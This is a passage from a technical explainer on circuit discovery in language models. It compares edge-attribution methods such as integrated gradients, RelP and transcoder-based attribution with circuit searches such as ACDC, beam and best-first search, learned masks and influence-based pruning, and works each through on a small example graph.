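As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few points. In the attention example above, averaging the slope at five points gives an estimated drop of 0.78, close to the true 0.88.

The scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This is different from the completeness of a circuit. It guarantees that if only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input gets a nonzero score. The method also gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

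The straight-line path is an assumption, so these properties don't establish integrated gradients as the only correct method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs singling out integrated gradients fix the path in advance. The baseline is also a choice. An all-black image is common for vision models and a zero vector for text, while circuit researchers usually use the counterfactual prompt. Some of the gradients also come from inputs unlike anything in the training data, since the point halfway between the embeddings of "parents" and "parent", for example, normally doesn't correspond to any word.

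To score edges, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov move the embeddings of the whole prompt from x′ to x in m steps and average the gradient at v:

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂Y/∂(input of v), evaluated at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

They found that m = 5 was enough, so the method takes roughly five times as much compute as attribution patching. Since most of the points lie away from the original prompt, the method also works with KL divergence.

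Marks and colleagues' version instead moves the unit's own activation from one value to the other and leaves the prompt unchanged. The compute it needs grows with the model's depth. Giving every head its own path is even slower. Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Arora and colleagues explain that neither version necessarily keeps the guarantee that scores add up, because the original proof concerns a network's inputs. For example, the version that moves the embeddings averages the gradients along the path, then multiplies the average by the unit's total change. This is accurate if the unit changes at a steady rate along the path. But if the unit changes only near the start, the average gives just as much weight to gradients from the rest of the path, where the unit isn't changing.

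### Linear attribution between features

Graphs built from transcoder features avoid the problem of curvature, since they use a model in which the connections between features are linear. Take a target feature j with encoder vector eⱼ and bias bⱼ. Before its ReLU, the feature computes

hⱼ = eⱼ · r + bⱼ

where r is the residual stream at that token, ignoring normalisation for now. This value is the feature's pre-activation. The stream is a sum, and the transcoder splits each MLP's share of it into activations times decoder vectors, Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, plus a bias and an error term. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, which is why an earlier feature at the same token contributes the zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ) given earlier.

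Features at other tokens act through attention. At token t, a head adds Σₛ Aₜₛ W r(s) to the stream, where r(s) is the stream at token s, Aₜₛ is the attention weight from t to s, and the matrix W transforms what the head copies. The weights A depend on the streams in a complicated way. Dunefsky and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues both freeze them at the values they had on the prompt, after which the head is linear too. A feature i at token s then contributes, through that head,

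zᵢ Aₜₛ (W dᵢ · eⱼ)

Freezing layer normalisation in the same way turns it into a constant factor on every contribution.

Information can also pass through several heads in a row, with one factor of A and W for each. The full edge weight is the sum of the contributions along every route from i to j that doesn't go through another feature. Ameisen and colleagues write it as zᵢ wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the combined weight of those routes. With a cross-layer transcoder, the edge weight also includes what the source feature writes at each layer before the target.

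Everything in the stream came from a token embedding, a feature, an error term or a bias. A feature's incoming edges therefore add up to its pre-activation, apart from the bias terms. For example, suppose a feature has three incoming edges, its bias is −0.3, and the normalisation factor is 1:

- A feature at the same token has an activation of 2, and dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5. It contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.
- A feature at an earlier token has an activation of 4. The head's attention weight is 0.6 and W dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, so it contributes 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2.
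- An error node's vector has a dot product of −0.4 with eⱼ. It contributes −0.4.

The edges sum to 1.8, and adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 1.5. This is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

Each edge measures a source's contribution to the pre-activation, not to the activation. Removing the second source would lower the activation from 1.5 to 0.3, a drop equal to its edge. Removing the first two sources together would lower the pre-activation to −0.7, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the activation would fall by only 1.5 even though the two edges add up to 2.2.

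Within the replacement model, a single edge has no approximation error, and integrated gradients would give the same number as the plain gradient. But the model is built on the assumptions that the transcoder imitates the MLPs well and that attention and normalisation would have stayed the same. If a feature matters because it changes where a head attends, its edges leave out that effect. The baseline is also zero instead of another prompt, so a feature that is active on nearly all text can have large edges. Cancellation between features appears as edges of opposite sign, but an edge's score doesn't show whether two routes within it cancel.

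Ameisen and colleagues compute the graph by running one backward pass for each target node, which gives the weights of all its incoming edges at once. Their 18-layer model has 88 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt would need about 1,760 backward passes, in addition to the compute used to train the dictionary.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, applies a similar linearisation to the original network and needs no dictionary. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula for attribution patching but changed how the gradient passes through each nonlinear step. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, as Arora and colleagues apply it to Llama 3.1 8B, the following quantities count as constants:

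- the number that normalisation divides by;
- the attention weights;
- the factor σ(x) in the SiLU function, SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function.

Freezing σ(x) reduces the problem of flat regions. The SiLU curve has zero slope at its minimum near x = −1.28, so an ordinary gradient there assigns no credit to anything upstream. The frozen factor is the curve's average slope between 0 and x, which is about 0.22 at that point.

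One nonlinearity remains, because a modern MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input. Suppose they are 3 and 4, with a product of 12. Multiplying each by its gradient gives 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, for a total of 24, so every path through the MLP would count double. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each multiplication, which brings the total back to 12.

With this rule, the total score stays the same from layer to layer and equals the output score. Arora and colleagues prove this for scores with a zero baseline, where each unit's score is its activation times its gradient. The proof doesn't cover differences between two prompts. The constants would have different values on the second prompt, so the scores may not add up to the change in output.

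RelP needs one backward pass to score every neuron, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. It also gave more faithful circuits in almost all of their comparisons. To score an edge from neuron s to neuron t, they multiply the activation of s by the gradient of t with respect to s. They then convert the result into a share of the output:

flow(s → t) = (score of s → t ÷ activation of t) × score of t

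If neuron s supplies a quarter of neuron t's activation, and t's score is 2, then 0.5 of the output passes along the edge from s to t. The method also blocks the gradient through the MLPs between the two neurons, which keeps indirect routes out of the score and improved the circuits.

Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against activation patching on 100 pairs of "Mary and John" prompts. They scored the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. The table gives the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching for four of their eight models, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

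| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The improvement for MLPs in the GPT-2 models is striking. But the results are much weaker for Qwen2 7B, by far the largest model tested, where RelP accounted for only 30 to 39 per cent of the variation in true effects. We can't tell from one large model whether size is the reason. These figures don't apply directly to the neuron-level traces of Arora and colleagues, because Jafari and colleagues did not freeze attention or score single neurons. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores are too large or too small overall.

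RelP also gives a unit no credit for changing a quantity that the rules freeze, and researchers have to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

### Scores from size and proximity

The cheapest scores use only the vectors from one ordinary forward pass. Kervadec and colleagues score an edge by the length of the vector it carries, as a share of all the vectors that arrive at the same node:

score(e) = ‖vₑ‖₁ / Σ ‖vₑ′‖₁

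Here vₑ is the vector on edge e, the sum runs over all edges into the node, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method assumes that an operation's impact is proportional to the size of its update.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, measure how close each incoming vector is to the total. They take the measure from an earlier method called ALTI. If a node's value is y = z₁ + … + zₘ, then

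proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

and an edge's score is its proximity divided by the sum of the proximities of all the edges into the node.

The two scores differ most when vectors cancel. Suppose three edges carry (10, 0), (−9, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). By size, they score 50, 45 and 5 per cent. By proximity, the first two score zero, since each is further from the total than the total is from zero, and the third scores 100 per cent. Neither result is satisfactory if the output depends on the first entry of the total, because removing the first edge would change that entry from 1 to −9.

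Neither formula includes the output under study, so a trace back from the final token is identical whether it is meant to explain "are" or "is". If one edge carries (10, 0) and another carries (0, 1), both methods give the first edge 91 per cent of the credit, even though removing it would not change a logit that depends only on the second entry. A large vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on any later unit, or may raise all logits equally. This omission matters less to Kervadec and colleagues, who wanted to recover the model's whole prediction.

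Ferrando and Voita's traces of "Mary and John" sentences contained most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, along with several heads that appeared in nearly every trace. Ferrando and Voita removed those generic heads by subtracting the results for prompts with three different names.

They also argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the comparison prompt. On the greater-than task, their scores for the relevant heads barely changed when the start year ended in "01", the original study's counterfactual, but fell when it ended in "00". This evidence weakens the case for patching less than they suggest, because their score measures how much a head contributes on each prompt, whereas patching replaces the value the head carries. A head can contribute equally on "32" and "01" and still pass on different information.

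Ferrando and Voita's method traced a batch of 50 sentences in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. But attribution patching is also far faster than ACDC, so speed is not a strong reason to give up gradients. Arora and colleagues' results on a public benchmark suggest that giving them up greatly reduces accuracy. Using heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1 as units, they measured how far circuits of various sizes fell short of perfect faithfulness, so lower scores are better. Ferrando and Voita's method averaged 0.59, and a random choice of edges averaged 0.74. RelP and ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08.

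## Search procedures that work back from the output

Edge scores show which connections are strong, but an explanation needs a set of edges that together produce the output. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) states the usual aim as

minimise |G′| subject to L(G′) ≤ L(G) + ε

where G is the full graph, G′ is a subgraph of size |G′|, L is the loss on the task, and ε is the increase in loss that the researcher will accept. Nobody can check every subgraph, since the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small allow 2³²⁴⁹¹ of them. Most methods therefore start at the output and decide about one edge, unit or path at a time.

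### A small example graph

A graph with 12 edges is enough to show how these methods differ. The output y has a value of 1.

- y receives 0.15 from each of four units, h1 to h4, and 0.40 from a fifth unit, h5.
- Each of h1 to h4 receives everything from a single unit, a, which receives everything from the token x3.
- h5 receives half its value from the token x1 and half from the token x2.

Suppose everything is linear, so cutting an edge removes exactly what it carries. Then *x3* supplies 0.60 of the output, all of it through *a*, while *x1* and *x2* supply 0.20 each. A good short explanation should mention *a*, but no edge leaving *a* carries more than 0.15 of the output.

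### ACDC

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts from the complete graph and deletes edges, visiting the nodes in order from the output to the inputs. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one by one by replacing the value the edge carries with the value from a counterfactual prompt and rerunning the model. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC deletes the edge.

```
H = all edges of the full graph G
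for each node v, from the output back to the inputs:
    for each edge w → v:
        H_new = H without w → v
        if KL(G, H_new) − KL(G, H) < τ:
            H = H_new
return H
```

KL(G, H) is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the subgraph, averaged over the prompts. The algorithm stops once it has tested every edge, so it needs about one forward pass per edge for each prompt. To get a circuit of a given size, the researcher has to try different values of τ. On the greater-than task, this procedure produced the 68-edge circuit in GPT-2 small.

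On the example graph, suppose ACDC tests each edge by the loss of output instead of the KL divergence, with τ = 0.18. Deleting the edge from h1 to y reduces the output by 0.15, so ACDC deletes it, and likewise the edges from h2, h3 and h4. Deleting the edge from h5 would reduce the output by 0.40, so that edge stays. The edges into h5 from x1 and x2 contribute 0.20 each, so both stay. The edges between x3, a and the four disconnected units no longer affect the output, so ACDC removes them too. It returns three edges, which produce 40 per cent of the output.

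Each of the four deletions passed the test, but together they increased the loss by 0.60. The formal aim limits the total loss, whereas ACDC limits only the increase at each step. With τ = 0.25 the result is worse. ACDC first keeps the edge from h5 to y, because deleting it would increase the loss by 0.40, and then deletes both of h5's inputs, because each deletion increases the loss by only 0.20. The one remaining edge has no input, so the output is zero.

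Conmy and colleagues found that results also depended heavily on the measure and the ablation. They tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero, but with counterfactual ablation it did poorly. On the "Mary and John" task, ACDC missed the heads that push against the correct name when the measure was the logit difference. Deleting such a head improves that measure, so the deletion always passes the test. With KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the model's predictions, ACDC kept those heads only at very small thresholds.

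### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita build the graph backward from the output instead of removing edges from the full graph. They run the model once, save its activations, and calculate what share each edge contributes to the node it enters. The search then follows every edge whose share exceeds a threshold.

```
current = {final node}
while current is not empty:
    next = {}
    for each node v in current:
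        for each edge u → v with share > τ:
            add u → v to the graph
            add u to next
    current = next
```

The search stops when it reaches the token embeddings or finds no more edges above the threshold. It never reruns the model, which makes it much faster than ACDC. It also works on a single prompt without a counterfactual.

The shares at each node add up to 1, so fewer than 1/τ edges can survive there. Ferrando and Voita's example trace for a "Mary and John" prompt uses τ = 0.04, which allows at most 24 edges per node. In a model with 32 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens, the last position receives 3,200 separate vectors from attention in each layer. A node that relied equally on all of them would lose them all. The threshold favors MLPs because the method splits attention into heads and source tokens but leaves each MLP whole. Ferrando and Voita suggest that separate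 thresholds for the two might help, but they did not try this.

On the example graph with τ = 0.18, the search gives the same result as ACDC. The edges from h1, h2, h3 and h4 each have a share of 0.15, which is below τ, so the search never reaches node a. It keeps h5, with a share of 0.40, and x1 and x2, each with a share of 0.50.

ACDC's threshold applies to an edge's effect on the final output, while Ferrando and Voita's applies to the edge's share of the next node. With τ = 0.25, their search would still keep h5, x1 and x2, and so would avoid ACDC's empty result. But it can also keep following a branch that contributes almost nothing to the output. For example, if each of the ten edges in a chain has a share of 0.20, they all pass a threshold of 0.18, yet the chain carries only about one ten-millionth of the output.

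### Keeping the strongest paths

Dunefsky and colleagues use a beam search to rank whole paths by how much each contributes to the target, which is usually a transcoder feature. The search calculates how much every earlier feature, attention head and token embedding contributes to the target, and keeps the N largest contributions. It then extends each of these N paths by one step and again keeps the best N.

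```
paths = [the target alone]
found = []
repeat L times:
    longer = every path in paths, extended by one earlier unit
    paths = the N paths in longer with the highest attributions
    add paths to found
merge found into one graph
```

To extend a path, the method replaces the target's vector with one for the unit it has just added. It scales the new vector so that its dot product with that unit's input equals the path's attribution so far. Contributions from earlier units are then shares of the original target. Apart from one forward pass to record the activations, the method needs only dot products. The search stops after L rounds and calculates at most L × N × M attributions, where M is the number of possible extensions for each path.

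The final step must count each contribution only once. In the example, the paths y ← h5, y ← h5 ← x1 and y ← h5 ← x2 all begin with the same step, so adding h5's contribution for each path would give 1.20 instead of 0.40. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore record every distinct beginning of a path and count it once. If several different beginnings end at the same unit, they add that unit's contributions. If four paths reached a through four different units, the contributions would add up to a's full 0.60.

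With N = 2, the search never finds those paths. In the first round it keeps h5, at 0.40, and one of the four weak units, say h1, at 0.15. In the second round it compares x1 and x2, at 0.20 each, with the path from h1 to a, at 0.15, and drops a. With N = 3, the graph includes a, but with a score of only 0.15. Each additional place in the beam adds another 0.15, until N = 6 gives the correct total. The search cuts the list to N before it merges the paths, so it ranks a unit on many weak paths by each path's contribution separately, not by their sum.

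The method also keeps the highest attributions rather than the largest in absolute size, so when there are enough positive paths to fill the beam, it discards a unit that strongly suppresses the target.

### Best-first search

A best-first search keeps a list of everything it could examine next and always picks the most important item. Ameisen and colleagues use this kind of search for long prompts, where the full attribution graph would take a lot of computation to build. They rank units by their influence on the output, summed over all the paths found so far.

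```
find the edges into the output
repeat until the number of explored units reaches the target:
    estimate the influence of every unit found so far
    choose the k most influential unexplored units
    find the edges into each of them
```

Exploring each unit takes one backward pass, so the researcher sets the amount of computation by choosing how many units to explore. Until the search explores a unit, the calculation treats it as an endpoint of the explanation, like an error node.

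In the example with k = 1, the search starts with the edges into y and explores h5 first, because its influence is 0.40. This reveals x1 and x2, which are tokens and have no inputs to explore. Next it explores the weak unit h1 and finds a, which has an influence of 0.15. Exploring h2 raises a's influence to 0.30, which puts it ahead of h3 and h4. The search then explores a and finds x3. After it explores h3 and h4, a and x3 each have an influence of 0.60, and the graph accounts for the whole output. This search differs from the beam search mainly because it adds up the contributions of the four routes before the ranking.

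The estimate of a's influence is zero until the search explores at least one of the units that a feeds, and the estimate stays too low until the search has explored all of them. If the same 0.60 had been spread over 60 units with 0.01 each, the search would have explored everything above 0.01 first and might have reached its target number before it found a.

Kervadec and colleagues rank edges instead of units in their method, s-Trace, where s is the number of edges the trace may contain.

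```
trace = {}
queue = all edges into the final node
while trace has fewer than s edges and queue is not empty:
    move the highest-scoring edge u → v from queue to trace
    if u is new to the trace:
        add all edges into u to queue
```

The score is an edge's share of the node it enters, as in Ferrando and Voita's search, though Kervadec and colleagues measure that share by the size of the vector. The search has no threshold, so even the weakest edge can enter the trace if the budget allows it. One run also gives the traces for all smaller budgets, because the edges enter in a fixed order.

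If the shares in the example serve as scores, the first three edges are the ones ACDC kept, and they recover 0.40 of the output. The fourth edge, from h1 to y, adds nothing yet because h1 has no input. The edges from a to h1 and from x3 to a come next because both score 1, and the six edges together recover 0.55. Each further pair of edges adds another weak route and 0.15 more of the output, until all 12 edges recover all of it.

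Because edges are ranked by their local share, the edge from a to h1 has the highest possible score even though h1 supplies only 15 per cent of the output. As soon as a weak unit enters the trace, its main inputs go to the front of the queue, ahead of stronger influences elsewhere. In the example this completes each route quickly, but in a large graph it could use up much of the budget on a branch that hardly affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues' ranking avoids this but requires recalculating influence as the graph grows.

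Kervadec and colleagues needed about 78 seconds per sentence to score the edges for a 13-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A30 chip, with sentences of about 40 words. Computing the traces for all 26 budgets took another 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Measuring how well those traces reproduced the model's predictions took over 19 minutes.

### Weak routes and opposing contributions

ACDC, the local threshold and the narrow beam all miss unit a because they evaluate each of its routes separately. Ablating a itself removes 0.60 of the output, so it would have revealed the omission. A researcher can therefore check an edge search by ablating the units it left out, especially those with many outgoing edges.

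The same failure would occur if ACDC worked from the inputs to the output. It would first test the edge from x3 to a and keep it, because that edge carries 0.60. It would then delete the four edges out of a one at a time, so the final graph would have an edge into a but none out of it. Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can leave similar fragments. *MINAR* (2026), which studies networks trained to carry out algorithms, prevents this by adding a complete path from input to output for each high-scoring edge. Each addition takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. The resulting circuit is connected, but it may not include all of a unit's weak routes.

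Opposing contributions also cause problems for local thresholds. Suppose a unit receives +8 from some inputs and −7 from others, for a net value of 1. An edge that contributes 0.9 supplies 90 per cent of the net value but only 6 per cent of the absolute total, which is 15. A search with a threshold of 18 per cent of the absolute total would discard that edge.

Real models contain cancellation on this scale. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that the contributions against the predicted token typically added up to about seven times the net contribution in favour of it. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, about a dozen components accounted for 90 per cent of a neuron's net input, but it took many thousands to reach 90 per cent of the sum of the contributions' absolute values.

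Using absolute rather than net values can therefore expand a graph from dozens of units to thousands. Net values, however, make the explanation look more complete than it is. In the example with +8 and −7, inputs worth 0.9 would count as 90 per cent of the explanation while representing only 11 per cent of the positive contributions, and the explanation would omit the negative contributions. Oskin offers some evidence that the small sets are meaningful. On average, keeping only eight components at the final position and setting the others there to zero was enough for the model to produce the same token. Keeping eight random components never achieved this in 115 predictions.

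### Limiting the total loss, and the order of tests

One way to stop small losses from adding up is to compare each new subgraph with the full model instead of with the previous subgraph. If the searcher allows a total loss of 0.18 in the example, ACDC can delete only one of the four weak edges, because the next deletion would bring the loss to 0.30. The resulting subgraph keeps 85 per cent of the output and includes *a*.

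This rule makes the order of the tests more important, because ACDC removes the weak edge it tests first. The original ACDC's results can also depend on order. Conmy and colleagues go through a node's inputs from later layers to earlier ones, and report one case in which a different order changed the result. Backup units are an obvious possible cause, because if either of two edges is enough to produce the output, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

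*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls such a pair an OR gate and proves that the smallest circuit with optimal faithfulness includes exactly one edge from each OR gate. Even a perfect search for that circuit would therefore leave out the backup, so the omission is not only a fault in ACDC. The circuit does include all the edges of an AND gate, where both inputs are needed, and of an ADDER gate, where each input contributes separately.

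The search in *LAWFUL* (2026) limits the total loss and reduces the effect of the order in which components are considered. It starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that brings the circuit closest to the full model's score. It pauses when the circuit recovers 30 per cent of that score, and at every further 10 per cent up to 90. At each pause, it tries removing the recent additions in eight random orders and keeps the smallest resulting circuit. Removing any one of the remaining recent additions would then drop the circuit below the target, but a smaller circuit may still exist.

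Searches that add one unit at a time have trouble when a route needs several units. In the example, if the search ablates everything outside the circuit, h5 is the best first choice because it adds 0.40. After that, adding h1 gains nothing without a, and adding a gains nothing without at least one of the four units it feeds. The scores then give no basis for choosing the next unit, so the search has to add units in an arbitrary order.

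A search's thresholds need checking, just as its order does. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a greedy search works back from a transformer's two-digit answers through its attention connections. The search keeps a connection if blocking it in the first layers that matter lowers accuracy by more than 0.02, then extends the block to more layers as long as each one adds at least a fifth of that first drop. It stops after two failures in a row. The paper repeats the search with nine combinations of these settings and tests the main circuit on examples the search did not use, but still describes the result as sufficient, "not a formally minimal or unique one".

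### Maximum flow and the best single path

Maximum flow uses all the routes from a token to the output at once instead of choosing between them. It treats each edge as a pipe with a limited capacity and computes how much could pass from the token to the output. In the example, if each edge's capacity is the amount of output it carries, the maximum flow from x3 is 0.60, since the four routes through node a can all be full at the same time. The maximum flow from x1 or x2 is 0.20. A ranking by best single path would put x3 last, because no route from it carries more than 0.15.

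Attention flow, an established method for estimating which tokens matter, applies this calculation to attention weights. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested it on four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They replaced each of 12 tokens per prompt with a similar one and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, regardless of their measured effect.

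The cause is that early tokens have more routes to the answer. Information moves only towards later positions, so an early token can reach the answer through many more intermediate positions than a late one. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes to the answer position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. If every edge has capacity c, the maximum flow from position s to position t is c(t − s + 1), which depends only on the distance between them.

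Jin and colleagues instead score a token by its best single path. If c is the strength of an edge, they give it a resistance of 1/c, and look for the path with the smallest total resistance. Let B(ℓ, j) be the lowest resistance from token j after layer ℓ to the answer. The search starts at the last layer and works down:

B(ℓ − 1, j) = min over i ≥ j of [1/c(ℓ, i, j) + B(ℓ, i)]

where c(ℓ, i, j) is the strength with which token i reads token j in layer ℓ. This finds the best path for every token exactly, in a few milliseconds. The calculation can be exact because the best route from a node is always one edge followed by the best route from the next node. Subgraphs have no such property, since the value of one edge depends on which others remain.

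Scores from the best path had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects of replacing tokens, and they beat attention flow on every dataset. This seems to contradict the example, where adding up weak paths gave the right answer and the best path gave the wrong one. The difference is probably that the example's edges measure contributions to the output, while attention weights show only where a head reads from, not what it copies or whether that affects the answer. Most of the extra paths in the attention graph may therefore carry nothing relevant. The tasks also favoured a single path, because the model had to find a word or letter in the prompt. In at least 94 per cent of prompts, the best path from the token that held the answer reached the answer position in a single jump.

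Adding up weak routes is therefore only as reliable as the scores on their edges. Ameisen and colleagues' influence measure also sums over many paths, but its edges come from contributions to particular features and logits, so Jin and colleagues' result does not directly apply to it. The measure could still give units at early positions too much influence, which would be worth checking.

### Learned masks

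Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give up the stepwise search and adjust all the edges together. They assign each edge from unit j to unit i a mask z between 0 and 1, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. The input to unit i becomes

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is the output of unit j on the original prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on the counterfactual one. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, a mask of 0 replaces its value completely, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent then changes the masks to reduce the KL divergence from the full model while a penalty pushes the number of edges towards a target. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns every mask into a decision to keep or delete.

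The example graph shows why adjusting edges together can help. Suppose each edge carries a penalty of 0.06, and the aim is to minimise the lost output plus the total penalty. The table shows the effect of adding weak routes to the three edges through h5.

| Circuit | Edges | Output lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| h5, x1 and x2 only | 3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| plus one route through a | 6 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
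| plus two routes | 8 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| plus three routes | 10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| plus all four routes | 12 | 0 | 0.72 |

Adding the first route makes the total worse, so a search that accepted only improvements would stop at three edges. The best circuit has all four routes, because they share the edge from x3 to a. Gradient descent from the full graph would keep all four in this example, since the benefit of each edge on them exceeds the penalty for including it, but it may not find the best circuit in other cases.

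Bhaskar and colleagues compared their method with ACDC and attribution patching on "Mary and John" sentences from 30 templates. Each method removed about 96.6 per cent of the edges of GPT-2 small, leaving roughly 1,100. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better, and the running time on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
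|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Learned masks | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

The learned masks take about the same time for any number of examples because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. The masks' advantage was smaller on easier tasks, such as sentences from a single template. The comparison used only counterfactual ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that a different ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

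The method needs a lot of memory. In an ordinary transformer, all units read from one residual stream, but here each unit may read a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store every output separately. For the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 chips. They found a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. They could interpret only a small region of the circuit.

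Other methods change the objective or the way of optimising it. *IBCircuit* (2026) looks for a circuit C that minimises

−I(Y; C) + β I(G; C)

where I measures the information that two quantities share, Y is the output, G is the whole graph, and β sets the balance. The circuit should reveal as much as possible about the output while taking in as little as possible from the rest of the model. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to carry out the search.

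The flexibility of learned masks is also a risk, because optimisation can find a subgraph that produces the right output differently from the model. Conmy and colleagues tested an earlier mask-learning method, which removed units rather than edges, on control networks that lacked the trained ability. The method could still improve its score to some extent, particularly with zero ablation, and they concluded that it was more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a circuit with perfect faithfulness can misrepresent the model's computation. Learned masks are therefore most useful for finding a small candidate circuit for a behaviour over many prompts. For one output on one prompt, a best-first search is easier to check, because the researcher can inspect the connection that brought each unit into the graph.

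## Pruning by total influence and grouping similar units

Several of the searches in the previous section dropped unit *a* because none of its four routes looked strong on its own. Ameisen and colleagues normally build the whole attribution graph for a prompt instead, and add up each unit's effect on the output over all paths before pruning anything.

### From edge weights to total influence

The method takes the absolute value of every edge weight and divides it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The results go into a matrix A, whose entry A(t, s) is the share of node t's input that comes from node s. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The matrix A² holds the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and the influence matrix adds them all up:

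B = A + A² + A³ + …

The graph has no loops, so the series stops once the powers exceed the length of the longest path. There is no need to calculate the powers one by one. Multiplying B by (I − A), where I is the identity matrix, cancels everything except A, and rearranging gives

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Each output token's row of B contains every node's influence on that token. When a graph covers several tokens, the method averages their rows, weighted by probability. For example, if a unit has an influence of 0.5 on a token with probability 0.6 and 0.1 on a token with probability 0.3, its score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33. By default, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source version of the method, traces enough output tokens to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

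### Cutting nodes, then edges

```
A = absolute edge weights, with each node's inputs scaled to sum to 1
B = inverse(I − A) − I
score each node by its influence on the output
keep the top nodes while their share of all influence is at most 0.8
recalculate A, B and the scores for the nodes that remain
score each edge s → t as A(t, s) × the score of t
keep the top edges until their share of all edge scores reaches 0.98
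```

An output node has no influence on itself, so for the edge scores the method uses its probability instead.

With these thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically get about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, though the reduction depends on the prompt's length, the model and the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar two-step method to a diffusion model, with separate thresholds for image and text units, and reports about 2.4 times fewer nodes and 10 times fewer edges. Even after pruning, a language model's graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

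In the example graph from the previous section, each node's inputs are already positive shares that add up to 1, so we can compute the scores directly. Unit *a* reaches the output through four two-step paths worth 0.15 each, which gives it an influence of 0.60. The influences of all the nodes add up to 2.6.

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 23% |
| x3 | 0.60 | 46% |
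| h5 | 0.40 | 62% |
| x1 | 0.20 | 69% |
| x2 | 0.20 | 77% |
| h1 | 0.15 | 83% |
| h2 | 0.15 | 88% |
| h3 | 0.15 | 94% |
| h4 | 0.15 | 100% |

*a* ranks highest, but the cut at 0.8 removes h1, h2, h3 and h4, and with them every connection between *a* and the output. When the method recalculates the scores, *a* has no influence, so the edge from x3 to *a* scores zero and disappears too. The three remaining edges are the same ones ACDC found, and they carry 40 per cent of the output. The recalculation also scales h5's share of the output up from 0.40 to 1, so a reader can't tell from the pruned graph alone that anything is missing. Ameisen and colleagues allow for this by counting the influence of deleted nodes as error when they evaluate a pruned graph.

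A graph pruned at a threshold of 0.8 can therefore explain much less than 80 per cent of the output. In the example, the surviving nodes had 77 per cent of the total influence but accounted for only 40 per cent of the output. Every node on a path gets credit for what passes along it, so long paths contribute more to the total than short ones. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds correspond only "very roughly" to the influence lost.

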